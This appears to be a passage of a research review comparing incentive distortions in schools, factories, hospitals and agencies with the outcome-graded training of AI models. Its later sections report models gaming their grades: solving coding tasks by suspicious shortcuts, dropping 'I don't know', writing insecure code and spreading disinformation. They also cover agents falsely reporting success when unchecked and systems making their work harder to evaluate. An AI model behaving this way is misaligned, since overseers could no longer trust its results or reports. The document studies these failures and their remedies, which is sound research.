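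The strength of the stakes is the hardest condition to compare. Koretz told Tes, a British magazine for teachers, that formal rewards and sanctions are unnecessary, because it is enough for teachers to believe that test scores are what will matter for them. The Indian bonuses were more than twice as large on average as the Kenyan prizes. They averaged 3% of annual pay, or 36% of a month's salary, which is within the range of the Kenyan prizes, but only 24 of the 50 Kenyan schools won, so the average Kenyan reward was about 16% of a month's salary. The larger Indian bonuses led to broader gains, but the far greater pressure on schools in Chicago led to narrower ones, so stronger stakes do not consistently make gains broader or narrower.

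The two trials also differed in who earned the reward and for how long. In Kenya, prizes went to whole schools, and teachers knew the scheme was temporary. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that a permanent scheme might have encouraged teachers to invest in long-term learning. In India, group and individual bonuses worked equally well in the first year, but individual bonuses did better in the second. For pupils who spent five years under the scheme, the effect of group bonuses was no longer statistically significant by the end of primary school. The Indian trial is the only one of these studies in which researchers randomly varied the design of the reward.

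## Measured and unmeasured work in firms, hospitals and public agencies

Researchers usually have to infer a teacher's neglect from a second exam, but in many other jobs they can check the neglected work directly, for example by counting faults in the product. Studies of factory workers, windscreen fitters, doctors and government agencies show that paying for the countable part of a job sometimes makes the rest worse, though less often than multitask theory might suggest. The harm was clearest where nobody could trace bad work to the person who did it.

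### Speed and defects in Chinese factories

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, ran a field experiment in five factories in Fujian, south-eastern China. The 126 workers did simple jobs on their own, such as packing alarm devices or winding metal thread for clock parts. The factories recorded how many units each worker produced. They inspected at most 5% of the units and kept no record of who had made them, so workers risked almost nothing by being careless.

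Sessions typically lasted three days. In the first round, the researchers only took measurements. They then gave a random half of the workers a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, which was on average 24% above the usual rate. The other half received a letter that just encouraged them to work hard. In the next round the two groups swapped. In one session, workers earned an average bonus of 25 yuan on top of a daily wage of 60 to 65 yuan.

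For the audit, the researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit, in a separate room or after the workers had gone home, and noted who had made it. The defect rate is the number of mistakes a worker made in an hour divided by the number they could have made. A worker who assembles 30 units in an hour, with five steps to get wrong in each, has 150 chances to make a mistake, so three mistakes give a defect rate of 2%.

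The bonus raised output by 16.2% compared with the encouraging letter, and Hong and colleagues estimate that it raised the defect rate by 72.4%. The second figure needs care because the simple averages show a smaller increase. The average defect rate was 0.9% in the first round, 1.2% after the encouraging letter and 1.6% under the bonus, so the bonus added four mistakes per 1,000 chances, an increase of a third over the letter.

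The larger estimate comes from modeling the logarithm of the defect rate. About a quarter of the hourly records had no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so Hong and colleagues added a tiny number (0.0000001) to every rate. On that scale, going from no defects to a rate of 1% counts as about 17 times as large a change as going from 1% to 2%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how often workers had an hour without defects. They report that the result holds under other adjustments and that the plain defect rate gives the same qualitative result. The fall in quality is credible, but its size is uncertain. Output still rose after subtracting the defects, so a factory could gain overall if faulty units were cheap to fix.

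The effect depended on how the factory normally paid its workers.

| Usual pay | Extra output under the bonus, compared with the letter | Rise in the defect rate under the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed hourly wage (three factories) | 29.0% | 97.0% |
| Piece rate, a payment for each unit (two factories) | 3.7% | Not statistically significant |

Hong and colleagues suggest that the piece-rate workers were already producing nearly as much as they could. In their version of the multitask model, someone on a fixed wage settles at a comfortable pace, where going slightly faster takes little effort. Someone on a piece rate is already working at a pace where each further unit is tiring, so the same bonus has a smaller effect.

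The piece-rate result is less reassuring because the model also predicts that workers on higher piece rates take less care to begin with. The bonus may have done no further harm in those two factories because the ordinary pay had already reduced workers' care. The experiment cannot establish whether this happened, since the factories made different products and had chosen their own forms of pay.

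The encouraging letter raised output by 9.4% over the first round without a statistically significant change in the modelled defect rate, so workers could evidently speed up a little without becoming careless. This suggests that the bonus drew their attention away from quality. But they also worked much faster under the bonus, and mistakes may be harder to avoid at that speed. The bonus lasted only a day or so, whereas under a permanent scheme customers' complaints would eventually reach the factory and managers might start checking quality.

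### When someone can see the work

Earlier studies of the same theory had given mixed results. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because, in most of them, the employer could see the quality of the work even if it did not pay for it, and the workers knew this. Workers who expected to keep their jobs therefore had a reason to be careful. In an earlier experiment that supports this explanation, Hossain and List (2012) offered quantity bonuses in one of the same factories, for tasks whose quality managers could observe, and found no sign that workers gave up quality for quantity.

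Chetty, Saez and Sandor (2014) found a similar contrast within a single job, in a study of academics who review papers for the *Journal of Public Economics*. When the journal paid reviewers for meeting a deadline, reports arrived much sooner. The quality of the reviewers' recommendations to the editor, who knows their names, did not change. Their reports to the papers' authors, who do not know their names, became slightly shorter. Shorter reports are not necessarily worse, so this is only a hint of neglect, but it appeared where the reviewers were anonymous.

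Workers who are unsure whether they are being monitored may also behave as if they are. In *Carrots That Look Like Sticks*, Al‐Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2015) sought to explain why piece rates often fail to lower quality. In their experiments, workers on a piece rate produced better work than workers on a flat wage. Their explanation is that workers do not know how well an employer can monitor them, and take the piece rate as a sign that it can check quality, since an employer that could not would be unwise to pay for quantity alone.

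That explanation is compatible with the damage in Fujian. The factory workers already knew how rarely anyone inspected their work, so a bonus gave them little reason to expect closer checks. New or temporary workers know less about how closely their employer checks. If the explanation is right, the protection may fade as they learn, and a short experiment would not show this.

### Paying for one's own mistakes

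An employer can also make workers bear the cost of poor work. In *Performance Pay and Productivity*, Lazear (1996) studied Safelite, the largest installer of car glass in the United States. In 1994 and 1995 the company moved its installers from hourly wages to a piece rate averaging about $20 per window, with a guaranteed minimum of roughly $11 an hour. Because the company made the change in stages, Lazear could use 19 months of records on about 3,700 installers to compare the same people under both systems.

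Output per worker rose by 36% after Safelite switched its installers to a piece rate. The same person installed 20% more windows, and the rest of the gain came from the piece rate helping Safelite keep and attract fast installers. The version published in 2000 gives the total gain as 44%, which is probably close to the same result, because the 36% is a difference in logarithms and converts to 43%.

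To protect quality, Safelite made installers replace windscreens they had fitted badly. A badly fitted windscreen usually breaks soon, and the company can tell who fitted it. That installer had to pay for the new glass and fit it unpaid before taking on any paid work. Suppose a careful installer fits four windscreens a day and 1% of them fail, while a hurried one fits five and 10% fail. If a job pays $20 and the glass costs $100, each failure costs the installer $120, so the careful installer earns about $75 a day on average and the hurried one $40.

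| | Careful | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Daily pay without the rule | $80 | $100 |
| Expected cost of failures | $4.80 | $60 |
| Daily pay with the rule | $75.20 | $40 |

Installers earn more by hurrying unless they have to bear the cost of failures. Safelite also used a variant in which a randomly chosen worker in the same shop did the repair, again without pay. Colleagues knew who had caused the extra work and put pressure on anyone who caused too much of it.

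This case is weaker evidence about quality than about output. Lazear explains why installers had good reason to be careful, but his productivity figures measure only how many windows they fitted. The rule also depends on faults that appear quickly and have one obvious cause. It would be much harder to apply to a bad diagnosis that comes to light years later, after several doctors have seen the patient.

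### Doctors and hospitals

Doctors in Quebec traditionally earned a fee for each service. In 1999 the provincial government offered hospital specialists the option of a fixed daily payment plus reduced fees, which weakened the incentive to do countable work for those who accepted. Dumont, Fortin and colleagues (2008), in *Physicians' multitasking and incentives*, combined survey answers with administrative records to see how the doctors who switched changed their work.

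Those doctors provided 6.15% fewer billable services and spent 2.57% fewer hours seeing patients. Because services fell by more than hours, the average time per service rose by 3.81%. Dumont and colleagues also found that the doctors spent 7.9% more time on teaching and administration, which had been unpaid under the old system. The theory predicts this if billable and unbillable work compete for a doctor's time.

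A doctor with less to gain from hurrying might be more thorough or merely slower, so more time per service does not prove better care. The researchers call it only a potential trade of quantity for quality. The scheme was also optional, so it may have appealed most to doctors who already wanted to teach more.

Paying doctors for quality has often had little effect. Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal (2010) examined pay for performance among American health maintenance organisations, insurers that provide care through their own networks of doctors. Hong and colleagues summarise the study as finding no noticeable effect on either the rewarded or the unrewarded aspects of care. The theory predicts neglect only when pay draws extra effort into the rewarded work, which apparently did not happen here, so the study is weak evidence that unrewarded quality holds up under performance pay.

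English hospitals are a better test because the measured outcome did improve. In the 2000s the government set high-profile targets for how long patients waited for treatment. Propper and colleagues (2010) compared England with other parts of the United Kingdom that had different policies. They found that the targets shortened waits, with no apparent decline in other aspects of care or in patients' health when they left hospital. The study could detect only harm that appears in hospital records, so it would have missed staff becoming less patient in conversations on the ward.

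### Targets at job-training centres

Agencies can also improve their results on a measure by changing what they report. Courty and Marschke (2004) studied centres that trained unemployed and low-income people under an American federal programme. The centres earned awards for meeting targets on measures such as the share of trainees employed when they left the programme. But they had some discretion over when to record that a trainee had left, so they could time their reports to win larger awards.

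If the target is 60% and a centre has already reported 65 successes among 100 trainees, it can report eight more trainees who have no job and still meet the target, with 65 out of 108, or 60.2%. A ninth would bring it below 60%, so the centre does better to delay that report until the next year. A centre that has no hope of reaching 60% can report all of its failures at once, since they no longer affect whether it meets the target.

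Courty and Marschke found that centres did time their reports in this way, which used up resources that could have gone into training. Delaying reports manipulated the measure, as some Chicago teachers did by cheating, and the lost training was the harm to unmeasured work. An inspector who checked only whether each reported job existed would miss both problems, because every report could be true.

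### Experiments in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can remove the differences between factories, hospitals and agencies, but they use artificial tasks. In an experiment by Fehr and Schmidt (2004), one participant played an employer and another played a worker. The worker had two tasks, and a contract could cover only one. The employer could offer a piece rate on that task or promise a bonus that nobody could enforce. Almost all workers on piece rates concentrated on the paid task and disregarded the other. The bonus produced much better results, because many employers rewarded effort on both tasks and the workers expected them to.

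In *Incentive Alignment and Reward Strength in Pay-for-Performance Contracts*, Nuno-Ledesma (2020) removed this kind of goodwill to isolate the effect of pay. Participants divided effort between two activities, A and B. Their pay depended on a performance score, while the employer's profit depended on quality, and the two activities counted differently in each. In a mildly misaligned version, B contributed about three times as much to quality as A, but the pay encouraged only 1.3 times as much effort on B. In a severely misaligned version, B contributed about seven times as much to quality, but A counted five times as much towards pay.

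If the weights in the score and in quality are drawn as two arrows, the angle between them, θ, measures the misalignment. The best piece rate is

β = (length of the quality arrow / length of the score arrow) × cos θ

The ratio of lengths was 5.7 in both versions, but the angle was 17.1° in the mild version and 70.8° in the severe one, so the best rates were about 5.4 and 1.9 respectively. As in the earlier argument for muted pay, the worse a measure reflects what the employer wants, the less pay should depend on it.

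Participants favoured whichever activity raised the score, at the expense of quality. But when Nuno-Ledesma raised the piece rate above its best level in the severe version, effort on both activities increased, and so did quality. Profit fell because quality did not rise enough to cover the extra cost. The model makes this pattern likely. Effort on A does not make B harder, so a higher piece rate gives nobody a reason to do less of B, although quality can still lag behind the score. The paper is a preliminary conference draft, so it deserves less weight than the published experiments.

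### Which safeguards mattered

The studies differ in what they rewarded and in how well anyone could check the rest.

| Study | What earned the reward | Audit measure | Unrewarded work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, fixed-wage workers | Units produced | Secret inspection of every unit | Fell |
| Fehr and Schmidt, piece rates | Effort on one of two tasks | Effort on the other task | Neglected |
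| Chetty and colleagues | Punctual reports | Recommendations to editors; length of comments to authors | Held; slightly shorter |
| Hossain and List | Units produced | Quality that managers could observe | Held |
| Propper and colleagues | Shorter waits | Other care and patients' health | Held |
| Al‐Ubaydli and colleagues | Units produced | Quality of the work | Rose |
| Dumont and colleagues | Services provided, with fees reduced | Time per service, teaching and administration | Rose when the fees fell |

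The evidence is strongest for inspection. Quality fell when factory workers were anonymous but held steady when managers could see it, and the journal's reviewers cut back only in the comments that did not carry their names. Hong and colleagues conclude that employers who cannot pay for every aspect of a job should try to observe the aspects they don't pay for, and perhaps publicise them. That advice is sensible, but none of the field studies randomly varied inspection while keeping the job and the bonus the same. An obvious test would be to repeat the Fujian experiment and tell only half of the workers about the inspectors.

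The effect of making workers liable for faults is harder to isolate, because Safelite could charge installers for their mistakes only if it knew who had made them, so inspection and liability came together. Liability has an advantage where faults become apparent without inspection, since the company needs to look only at the windscreens that customers bring back.

Norms probably kept the damage from being worse. Even under the bonus, with almost no chance of being caught, the Fujian workers avoided more than 98% of the mistakes they could have made. Hong and colleagues also cite experiments in which workers repaid generous wages with better work, even though their pay did not depend on quality. Professional duty may have had a similar effect in English hospitals, but Propper and colleagues' results could equally reflect public scrutiny or spare capacity.

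Firms, hospitals and public agencies provide less evidence than the Indian schools that measured and unmeasured tasks help each other. Quebec's doctors did more teaching when billing paid less, which suggests that the two kinds of work compete. The Fujian workers who received only the encouraging letter produced more without clearly making more mistakes. This shows that they had some slack, but not that working faster made them more careful.

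Employers also choose how to pay, which affects what researchers can observe. Lazear argues that firms still paying by the hour must find that the benefits, such as cheaper monitoring and perhaps better quality, outweigh the lost output. Piece rates should therefore be more common in jobs like fitting windscreens, where a firm can count the work cheaply and bad work soon comes to light. Studies of firms that chose piece rates will tend to find little harm, and they are a poor guide to what would happen if an employer introduced piece rates where nobody can check the work.

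## How closely trained models resemble teachers and workers

A researcher can train two copies of the same model with different grading, which no school or factory can do with its staff. Some of the evidence on models therefore has fewer confounding factors than anything from classrooms or workplaces, although most of the controlled experiments used small open models. The table compares models with teachers and workers on seven features, with one or two results for each.

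| Feature | Teachers, workers and agencies | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Gains that shrink on an audit measure | Texas fourth-graders' reading rose by 0.31–0.49 standard deviations on the state test and 0.13–0.15 on the national one | Wen and colleagues' models won more human approval but were barely more accurate |
| Decline or lag in what is left out | Hong and colleagues' fixed-wage workers made more mistakes under a bonus; Kenyan pupils' scores on unrewarded exams hardly moved | Shi and colleagues' models almost stopped saying "I don't know"; Yao and colleagues' model wrote far less secure database code, while its type labels stayed as poor as before |
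| Spillover to unmeasured qualities | Indian pupils gained in science and social studies, which carried no bonus | Chandna and colleagues' model became more accurate when a preference-based grader could read the source |
| Concentration near the threshold | Chicago pupils in the middle of the range gained, but the weakest did not | GRPO learns nothing from problems that the model always or never solves |
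| Cheating | Jacob and Levitt estimated serious cheating in at least 4–5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year | Without a monitor, the Qwen team's models solved 28.6% of bug-fixing tasks by a suspicious shortcut |
| What happens when the incentive ends | Kenyan schools' lead on the prize formula fell from 0.22 to 0.03 standard deviations | The change stays in the model, and Gao and colleagues could not bring back abstention once training had removed it |
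| Remedies that work | Managers who can see the work; making workers pay for their own faults | Adding the quality to the grade; a monitor or verifier whose verdict changes the score |

Score inflation looks much the same in schools and in AI training. Texas's gains may have depended partly on a test that stayed predictable from year to year. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) reports a similar result in a game for two AI agents. Each agent picks from a list of options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can identify the unsafe option, and to do so it must pay a fee and give up the chance to earn a reward on a question of its own. It can then post a warning.

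Malenfant used an automatic tool that rewrote the models' instructions to raise the game's score, which counts correct choices and subtracts the fees. When Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 played both agents, the share of games in which both chose correctly rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the rate at which they paid for information fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new instructions relied on a pattern in the practice games, where the unsafe option always had the highest advertised value. Removing the pattern cut success to 12.5%, and reversing it cut success to zero. The tool changed the instructions and not the model, so the experiment is only a parallel to outcome-graded training.

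Spillover seems to depend on the same condition in both fields, which is that the same work improves both qualities.

Cheating is harder to compare, because a teacher who changes pupils' answers knows the rules and risks punishment, whereas training rewards a model for a copied fix as for any other success unless someone adds a check. Wang and Huang conjecture that a system above some level of ability will spend part of its resources on making its work harder to evaluate. They offer only a partial proof and say that testing the idea would require more capable systems.

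### Pupils and problems far from the pass mark

Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, showed that the weakest pupils did not share in Chicago's gains when schools were judged by pass rates. A press article quoted in their slides on the paper describes how this can happen: "We were told to cross off the kids who would never pass." Staff also had to cross off the pupils who would have passed if tested the next day, which left those near the pass mark.

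Similarly, in pass/fail training with GRPO, a problem has no effect on the model if every attempt in the group passes or every attempt fails, because the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, each attempt in a group of 16 failures gets 0 − 0 = 0, and each attempt in a group of 16 passes gets 1 − 1 = 0. If eight of the 16 pass, the average is 0.5, so the passes get +0.5 and the failures get −0.5, and training can favour whatever the passes had in common.

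Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, give the chance that a group of G attempts carries no signal, where p is the model's chance of solving the problem on any one attempt:

p^G + (1 − p)^G

The chance that four attempts all succeed or all fail is 12.5% for a problem the model solves half the time, 41% for one it solves a fifth of the time, and 81% for one it solves either 5% or 95% of the time. With 16 attempts, that last figure falls to 44%.

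The strength of the signal follows the same shape. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) describes a curve that peaks when half of the attempts succeed, with problems that a model almost never solves, which it calls the "dead zone", at one end. Under the standard formula, which also divides by the standard deviation, a lone success among 16 attempts gets an advantage of 3.87, while each of eight successes gets only 1. The eight successes still have a combined advantage of 8, about twice as much.

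Nie and colleagues logged 800 groups of four attempts while training Qwen3.5-9B on grade-school mathematics. Every attempt failed in 54.75% of the groups and every attempt passed in 14.5%, so the model learned nothing from more than two-thirds of them. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that checkpoints with a larger share of never-solved problems tended to perform worse relative to others (a correlation of −0.86). This is weak evidence that the unsolved problems caused the worse performance, because a weaker model will also fail more problems.

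In both Chicago's schools and GRPO, therefore, cases far from the threshold offer no gain, but the causes differ. Someone in a school decides that time spent on a weak pupil will not improve the school's results, whereas in GRPO the training signal is lost without any such decision, when the group's mean reward is subtracted from each reward.

The remedies for models and schools therefore differ. Nie and colleagues kept the pass/fail grade but replaced the group's average with a fixed reference, so that every pass counted as +1 and every failure as −1. Over seven runs with groups of four, accuracy averaged 73.8%, against 28.4% with the group baseline and 25.5% before training. With groups of eight, the group baseline reached 81.7% and the fixed reference 85.8%, so the problem is probably smaller for developers who use larger groups, as DeepSeek did with 16. A school judged by its pass rate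 would have little reason to help its weakest pupils until officials changed what they measured, even if the rate were used in a different calculation.

Neglect also affects models and pupils differently. A neglected pupil learns nothing from a classmate's tutoring, but every problem trains the same model, so progress on middling problems can make harder ones solvable. This benefit seems limited. In a separate check, Nie and colleagues' fixed reference raised the chance of solving a problem in one attempt by 11.9 percentage points, but the chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts by only 2.2. Training had mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

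### Effort that costs the model nothing

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, neglect arises because effort is a burden to the worker. A factory worker who stops checking each unit saves effort, but a trained model gains nothing comparable by doing less. Under a pass/fail grade, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens earns the same reward as one of 300, unless the developer limits length or penalizes each token.

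Several of the trained models gave longer answers, whereas workers saving effort would be expected to give shorter ones wherever the grade allowed it. Answers more than doubled in length in Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT run, and Kirchner and colleagues' model began to solve each problem in several ways. Saving effort explains the loss of abstention even less well, because saying "I don't know" takes fewer words than guessing, and right-or-wrong grading directly discourages abstaining.

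A developer can, however, write a cost into a model's payoffs, and Malenfant tested how models respond. In this version of the game, scripted partners guaranteed that the team would succeed if the tested model paid for information and fail if it didn't. Team success was worth 1 point, of which the model received a share α. Paying for information cost the fee, k, plus the 0.35 points that the model could have earned on its own question. Paying therefore raised the model's own score only if

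α > 0.35 + k

With a fee of 0.10, a model that maximized only its own score would pay the fee if its share were 0.5 but not if it were 0.4. Malenfant varied the share and the fee over 3,015 decisions per model. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched at shares that were, on average, within 0.03 of those predicted for such a model.

Claude Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of the decisions where paying lowered its own score, and Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3%, mostly when the incentive was well below the boundary. Both models had answered every question about the payoffs correctly, and in their written reasons they sometimes put protecting the other agent first. Fable 5 was less generous in the full game, where it paid 55.6% of the time with no fee and 5.6% with a fee of 0.15. The experiment shows that some models act on a cost when their instructions state one, but it is not evidence that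 training on outcomes gives a model a cost of its own.

### After the reward stops

Teachers and workers can return to old habits when the pay changes, and the Kenyan schools' lead on the prize formula vanished within a year. Training changes the model itself, so its habits persist until a developer retrains it, even though nobody is still grading its answers to reward it. An audit of a finished model therefore measures its behavior after the incentive has ended.

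Adding a reward for a behavior may not bring it back once a model has stopped doing it. Gao and colleagues found this when they began rewarding abstention after their model had already stopped abstaining. Training can reinforce only what the model still sometimes does, whereas a worker can respond to a new contract the day they read it.

Observation also affects workers and models differently. Hossain and List's factory workers kept up their quality when managers could see it, even though their bonus depended only on quantity. Observing a model doesn't change its training unless the observer's verdict affects the score, as it did with the Qwen team's monitor.

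When a contract can't fully describe the work, another remedy economists propose is to sell the business to the worker, who then bears all the consequences. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* suggests an equivalent for AI, in which a system that labels photographs on a social network could also gain reward for the network's size and advertising revenue and lose reward for bad publicity. Safelite applies a small version of this idea by making installers pay for their own faulty windscreens. Rewarding models this way carries a risk, since El and Zou's models spread more disinformation in several of the runs that rewarded them for winning over an audience.

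### Weaker pay and weaker training

Holmstrom and Milgrom advised tying pay less closely to measured work when nobody can measure the rest. An article on VoxEU, a site for economists' commentary, calls the timing of American school reform ironic. The reform's supporters wanted schools to adopt business practices just as economists were trying to explain why firms rarely tie pay to objective measures.

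*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* applies the advice to a self-driving car. A developer can easily reward a fast arrival but can hardly reward courtesy towards other drivers, so it may be best to reward speed less strongly than the developer could. Sometimes the developer should omit an easily specified reward altogether. The paper compares such a reward to a garage paying mechanics for each completed repair, which encourages them to recommend repairs that customers don't need.

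Incentives are harder to weaken in training than in a contract. An employer can halve what a worker earns from extra effort by halving the commission, but halving every reward under GRPO changes nothing because the formula divides by the spread of the rewards. A developer has to train for fewer steps instead, or penalise drift from the reference model more heavily.

Either choice leaves the model closer to where it began, which limits what muting can achieve. Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder divides the work as the owner wishes when paid a fixed fee, but a lightly trained model still behaves like the model it started from, which may already invent birthdays or write insecure code.

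Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under stated conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that optimises a fixed objective based only on outcomes will cause a catastrophe, and that limiting its capability by the right amount produces valuable outcomes instead. Muted pay weakens a worker's incentive without reducing their skill, whereas this remedy limits what the agent can do. The paper offers no experiment on how to find how much to limit capability.

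### Whether the multitask model applies

Wang and Huang call the relationship between a designer and an AI system "a precise instance" of the multitask problem. The designer corresponds to the employer, the evaluation to the performance measure, and a finite computing budget to the worker's cost of effort. They assume only that a model behaves as if it weighed one quality against another, which is a common position in economics.

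They also propose a check borrowed from the theory of consumer choice. A shopper who picks basket A when basket B costs no more should not pick B on another day when A is cheaper. A researcher could vary a model's token budget and how much each token improves quality, then look for such reversals. If there were none, some set of weights would describe the model's choices, whatever happens inside it.

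The objection is that the prediction of neglect can be correct for a different reason. Training makes the features of high-scoring answers more likely, whether or not they are useful, and a quality can decline simply because it is less common in those answers. This does not require the model to divide a budget among qualities, so a correct prediction is not evidence that they competed for anything.

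Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that a conflict arises whenever the stated reward differs from what the designer wants. This answers a related doubt, that there should be nothing to bargain over because a designer sets an AI system's goal, whereas human workers have their own interests. The argument is a good defence of comparing rewards with contracts, but it doesn't depend on effort being burdensome or scarce, so it doesn't support Wang and Huang's budget.

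In another of their examples, a robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks over a vase in its path, while a person paid only for moving boxes walks around it, because law, custom and concern for reputation add unwritten terms to the contract. Language models may fall somewhere between the two, since they learn from human writing, and Fable 5 often protected the other agent to its own disadvantage. But training can alter a model's nearest equivalent to a sense of right and wrong, whereas a bonus leaves a worker's largely unchanged.

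Other researchers have replaced the missing cost of effort in different ways. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) assumes a hidden cost that rises with the square of effort, and cautions that parameters such as the agent's weight on future tasks are not feelings. In its model, any bonus for claimed success leads the agent to report success whenever nobody checks. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) treats the language model as the agent but limits its response with an entropy term. This term keeps some probability on lower-scoring answers, so it acts like the drift penalty.

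Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan replace the worker's cost of effort with limits on the mixtures of qualities a model can produce. Some models may be unable to avoid hallucinations without getting worse at something else. They liken these limits to Holmstrom and Milgrom's substitutes and complements. The limits seem a more natural counterpart to the cost of effort than a computing budget, because they allow a trade-off between, say, brevity and accuracy without assuming that brevity uses computation. However, their analysis covers prompting rather than training, and they tested it only on a small task, generating lists of references.

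The two accounts differ on several predictions. If a limited budget causes neglect, more computation should improve the ungraded qualities. The leaderboard results for Claude Opus 5.5 fit this prediction, since its code was less eroded and less verbose at higher effort, although extra effort could improve code whatever the cause of its faults. Wang and Huang also predict that giving the same model more tools will make it neglect ungraded qualities more. Ten tools can form 45 pairs and 20 tools can form 190, so the number of interactions that could go wrong grows much faster than the number of tools, and evaluators will probably fall behind.

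If neglect comes from reinforcing whatever accompanies success, even a quality that takes no effort can disappear, as abstention did. Offering a reward for a quality should also have no effect if the model never shows it, as Jha and colleagues found with Granite on open-ended mathematics. An agent that compared payoffs would instead have abstained on the problems it was likely to get wrong. The size of a penalty can also stop mattering, as Che and colleagues showed for GRPO, whereas the size of the incentive is central in the multitask model.

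A direct test would train copies of one model on the same grade with different limits on answer length, then audit the ungraded qualities. The budget account predicts that copies with more room will neglect those qualities less. The alternative predicts about the same neglect in every copy, provided that the same features accompany high scores. Those features might differ between copies because a tight limit also changes which answers succeed, so the researchers would need to check what the high-scoring answers in each copy had in common.
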